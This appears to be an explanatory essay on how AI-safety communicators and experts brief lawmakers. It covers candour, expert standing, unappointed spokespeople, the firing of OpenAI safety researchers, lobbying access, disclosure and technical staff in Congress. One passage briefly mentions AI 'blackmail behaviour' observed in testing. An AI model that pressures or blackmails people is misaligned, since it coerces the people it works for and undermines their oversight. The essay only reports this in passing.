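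A commenter who preferred imperfect regulation to none replied with a numerical example. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI improves slowly enough to give us warnings and a 20% chance that it improves too fast. One strategy works half the time if progress is slow and never if it is fast, and another works 5% of the time either way. The first has a 40% chance of success and the second 5%, and the first would still be ahead if slow progress were only 11% likely. But the result depends on the 50% and 5% success rates, which the commenter made up. The example also treats the strategies as alternatives, and another commenter pointed out that advocates can ask for modest rules and talk about extinction in the same meeting.

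The best defence of softening the message is that tact isn't deception. It is sensible for an expert to start with cyberattacks, because the staffer already understands them, and discuss loss of control ten minutes later. Softening becomes a problem if the expert never mentions loss of control. A good test is whether the lawmaker would feel tricked after reading everything the pair has published.

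It isn't clear how much being blunt reduces a speaker's access to policymakers. Beall told the committee that people might lose control of superintelligence, and its members were as polite to him as they were to Clark. But Beall also promised American dominance, and being heard politely doesn't mean that anyone will invite him back. A pair can protect themselves to some extent by agreeing beforehand on one thing they will say however the meeting goes, such as that they both think AI could kill everyone.

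### Who counts as an expert?

Staffers who need a briefing on AI usually can't tell a good AI researcher from a bad one. At the June 2025 hearing, Congressman Johnson asked Clark whether getting safety right might make the United States lose the race with China. Clark said that safety and speed hadn't conflicted so far, and pointed out that airbags and seat belts had helped to sell cars. Johnson answered that he wanted to believe him, and that "obviously you are an expert and I am not". But the question was technical and commercial, while Clark's job was policy, and his company sells itself partly on safety. Johnson then got a second opinion from Thomas Mahnken, a military strategist who heads a defence think tank. Mahnken said that too much emphasis on safety could absolutely slow the country down.

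People within AI safety also disagree about who is an expert. A group of critics wrote that they had heard that Conjecture, a London AI safety company, misrepresented itself to government by presenting its people as experts with stature in the field "when in reality they are not". TurnTrout, a forum user, asked what they meant and objected that they had made a personal judgement sound like common knowledge. The critics replied that they thought Conjecture's research was of low quality. They also had the impression, from talking to many senior researchers, that the field didn't consider Conjecture a top alignment organisation.

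Erik, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), thought this was the wrong standard, even though the critics had ranked CHAI above Conjecture. He thought a government adviser should have thought deeply about the problem, know the range of opinion in the field and understand AI more generally. Judging mostly from talks and podcasts, he thought Conjecture's head, Connor Leahy, did decently well by that standard. Erik could think of more expert people, but closer to 10 than 100. He added that some people at CHAI barely think about safety, so an employer's name is a poor guide to expertise.

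The critics have a point that a research record is one of the few things an outsider can check, and if Leahy claimed a standing he didn't have, he misled people. But doing good research and giving good advice take different skills. Many excellent researchers couldn't describe the views of colleagues they disagree with, which is much of what a government needs. The misrepresentation is an allegation, since nobody in the exchange claimed to have been at one of Conjecture's meetings. The critics had "heard" about them, and Erik said he had no special insight.

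Erik suggested a more useful test, which is whether the adviser presents very controversial views as the consensus in the field. A pair can apply this test to itself. The expert can say early in the meeting which of their claims other specialists would dispute, and give the staffer the name of one of those specialists.

Whether an expert's views are representative matters more in a pair because the communicator usually chooses the expert. Suppose nine researchers put the risk of catastrophe at about 5% and a tenth puts it at 60%. If the communicator brings the tenth because he is the most gripping speaker, the communicator hasn't lied, but a policymaker's staffer will think that experts put the risk at 60%. There is no documented case of a communicator choosing an expert this way, though it would be hard to detect.

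### Spokespeople nobody appointed

The AI safety movement has no elected leaders, so journalists and politicians choose its spokespeople. The feminist writer Jo Freeman described the same problem in the women's movement in the early 1970s. She argued that a movement without formal leaders still has informal ones, often a network of friends, and that the press makes stars of people who may never have wanted to speak for anyone else. The other members resent the stars but, having never appointed them, can't remove them. CAIS could dismiss John Sherman, but no organisation can stop television producers from inviting Eliezer Yudkowsky.

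Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, became one of the best-known figures in effective altruism. When his fraud came to light, it damaged the reputations of thousands of people in the movement who had never chosen him to represent them.

Outsiders also sometimes hold people responsible for a movement they don't lead. Anthropic employees sometimes have to answer for campaigners who want much stricter regulation than Anthropic does. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which supplies more than half of the field's funding, never asked to lead effective altruism, but many people treat it as the head of the movement.

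Informal leaders have often earned their influence by doing good research or being right early, and an election might replace them with someone worse. Still, some people in the movement want formal leaders. One suggestion is a spokesperson with a narrow mandate and a short term. Another is a kind of parliament, with seats for the main clusters of opinion that a survey finds. Nobody has tried either. Some members want to stop AI development and others want to make it go well, so it is hard to see whom both groups would elect.

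A simpler remedy is for the pair to say whom it represents. "Our organisation has 12 staff and this is our view" is less impressive than "the AI safety community believes", but it is true. The expert also needs to be able to leave the pair. The physicists of 1939 never formally appointed Alexander Sachs, but when they began to doubt him, they set a deadline after which they would look for someone else.

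### When an employer controls the expert

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it, and they can lose their jobs for talking to outsiders. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both sides.

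OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it didn't explain what the researchers had done. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company answered their public letter with a statement and an internal memo.

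Korbak says OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside group it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He answered that talking to METR was his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe Korbak as the technical point of contact for METR in that investigation. They write that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that none of them was the source of a leak to the press. They also complain that if conduct that was normal a month ago is now grounds for dismissal, their former colleagues can only guess where the line is. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that the three consider OpenAI's reasons for firing them pretexts and fear that it will retreat from a recent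 safety commitment. OpenAI denies both.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a rule mainly against people who annoy it. In their letter, the researchers mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. This slightly supports OpenAI's account, because the company evidently tolerated a good deal of open disagreement, but firing 394 people at once would also be much harder than firing three. The researchers fear that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which seems likely, but nobody has measured it.

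OpenAI also has legitimate secrets. Someone who investigates a break-in may learn how to repeat it, and a company that let its staff share such details freely would be irresponsible. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is a slight exaggeration, since METR published a detailed report on the break-in, but METR was involved only because OpenAI had invited it. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on its models in place until there was independent oversight (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The letter wasn't legally binding, so he could refuse.

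If a pair's expert works for an AI company, the pair should get the employer's permission in writing and tell the lawmaker which subjects are off limits. Otherwise the lawmaker can't tell whether the expert is silent because nothing happened or because the company's lawyers forbade an answer. An expert who has left the industry can speak more freely, but is probably still bound by a confidentiality agreement and has knowledge that is going out of date. Experts at advocacy groups also answer to bosses and donors. A researcher at a group that raises money by warning of extinction might find it awkward to tell a staffer that the risk has fallen.

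### Access for its own sake

Orpheus worries that the field will give too much money and power to people who "play the game", build up influence and never use it. He doesn't name anyone, and the charge would be hard to prove, because outsiders can't tell a patient communicator from a timid one. For example, someone who has met with a committee staffer for two years without asking for anything may be waiting for the right bill.

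Waiting can make sense. Orpheus accepts that a good relationship with a particular person may have only a 1 to 10% chance of ever becoming extremely relevant. If the chance is 5% and the relationships are independent, a communicator with 20 of them has a 64% chance that at least one will matter (1 − 0.95²⁰). But a twenty-first would add less than two percentage points, so at some point the communicator would do better to ask existing contacts for something than to look for more.

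The team model may make this problem worse. An employer can put the number of meetings a communicator held in its annual report, but nobody can easily count the requests that the pair decided not to make. Orpheus recommends that people say more openly what policies they want and what they have won and lost. Before its first meeting, a pair could also write down a date by which it will make its request, even if that ends the relationship.

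### Reviewing, correcting and disclosing

Of the remedies, expert review of written materials probably does the most good for the effort involved. It takes a few hours, and it got an advocacy group to change its page on hacking. The reviewer has to know the subject, though, and most AI researchers aren't experts on cybersecurity or biology. Someone also has to repeat the review, because accurate statements can go out of date. Clark wrote in June 2025 that Anthropic had not yet seen the blackmail behaviour in the real world. That was a careful sentence at the time, but an advocate who copies it into a briefing today has to check whether it still holds.

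Review can't catch what people say aloud, so the expert also needs a right to correct the communicator in the room. This only works if the expert dares to use it. If the communicator runs the organisation and pays the expert's salary, the two should agree in advance that corrections are routine. Correcting the lawmaker is harder. Beall would have had to use some of Johnson's five minutes to explain that he had only said "perhaps one of". It is easier in a private office, and the pair can put the correct version in its follow-up email, which the staffer will consult when writing the memo.

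Another remedy is to make the same claims to every audience, even if a podcast listener and a committee lawyer need them explained differently. Anthropic didn't do this on jobs, when its chief executive made a dramatic prediction in public and its head of policy asked Congress for more data. Clark wasn't entirely consistent within the hearing either. He told Johnson that safety and speed didn't yet conflict, then told Khanna that compulsory testing illustrated the challenge of balancing the two. Keeping the claims the same means leaving out arguments that would persuade one audience but embarrass the pair in front of another, though the pair should avoid most of those arguments anyway.

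The pair should also disclose its funding and employers before anyone asks. Representative Ashley Hinson asked Clark how Anthropic managed conflicts of interest, given that members of its team had held influential roles at Open Philanthropy and in the Biden administration. Clark didn't address the question, saying instead that the company had a simple goal, to win the race and make reliable technology, and that it worked with people from a variety of backgrounds. He could have said in two sentences who had worked where and what Anthropic stood to gain from the policies he recommended.

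Disclosure lets a staffer know that a visitor has an interest, but not how much to discount what the visitor says. An opponent can also use the name of an unpopular donor to avoid discussing the argument. It is still better for the staffer to hear the name from the pair than from the opponent.

### Technical staff inside government

All of these remedies rely on the advocates to police themselves. A legislator with their own technical adviser could check the pair's claims and wouldn't have to guess whether its expert was competent.

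Several fellowships try to provide such advisers. Transformer describes the Horizon Fellowship, which places experts in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress, which places technologists in members' offices. The Foundation for American Innovation instead trains mid-career conservative staff who already work in Congress or the administration. Critics complain that such fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. They worry that a fellow might help write the rules for a company that supports the fellowship, though Transformer reports no case of a fellow bending a law to suit a funder. The same worry would apply to a fellowship funded by donors who fear AI, since they also favour particular policies.

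Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks these programmes are broadly good, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise when it could hire people itself. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the old Office of Technology Assessment.

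That office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money, slightly less than Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying in a year. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks a modern equivalent would need closer to $100 million. That would still be a tiny part of federal spending.

The executive branch also needs technical people. Clark told the committee that the Department of Commerce needed more technical staff to design and monitor export controls. In his written answers, he asked Congress to fund a team at the government's AI testing centre that understood both AI and national security, and admitted that Anthropic had less expertise in national security than the government. The proposal is sensible, but it also suits Anthropic, which would prefer voluntary testing by people it knows to compulsory testing by strangers.

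Other countries have tried different ways of giving their governments technical expertise. Germany kept its equivalent of the Office of Technology Assessment and had a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT came out. Canada has a group of about a dozen experts who regularly advise policymakers. Britain exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits so that it could compete for researchers.

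Pay may be the hardest part of hiring technical staff for Congress, which can't come close to matching the salaries and shares that AI companies offer. Kosar doesn't expect Congress to attract the best researchers, but a staffer doesn't have to be one to notice when a visitor presents a possibility as a certainty. Congress could fund such staff whenever it liked, but voters tend to think it has too many staff already, so few politicians want to argue for hiring more.
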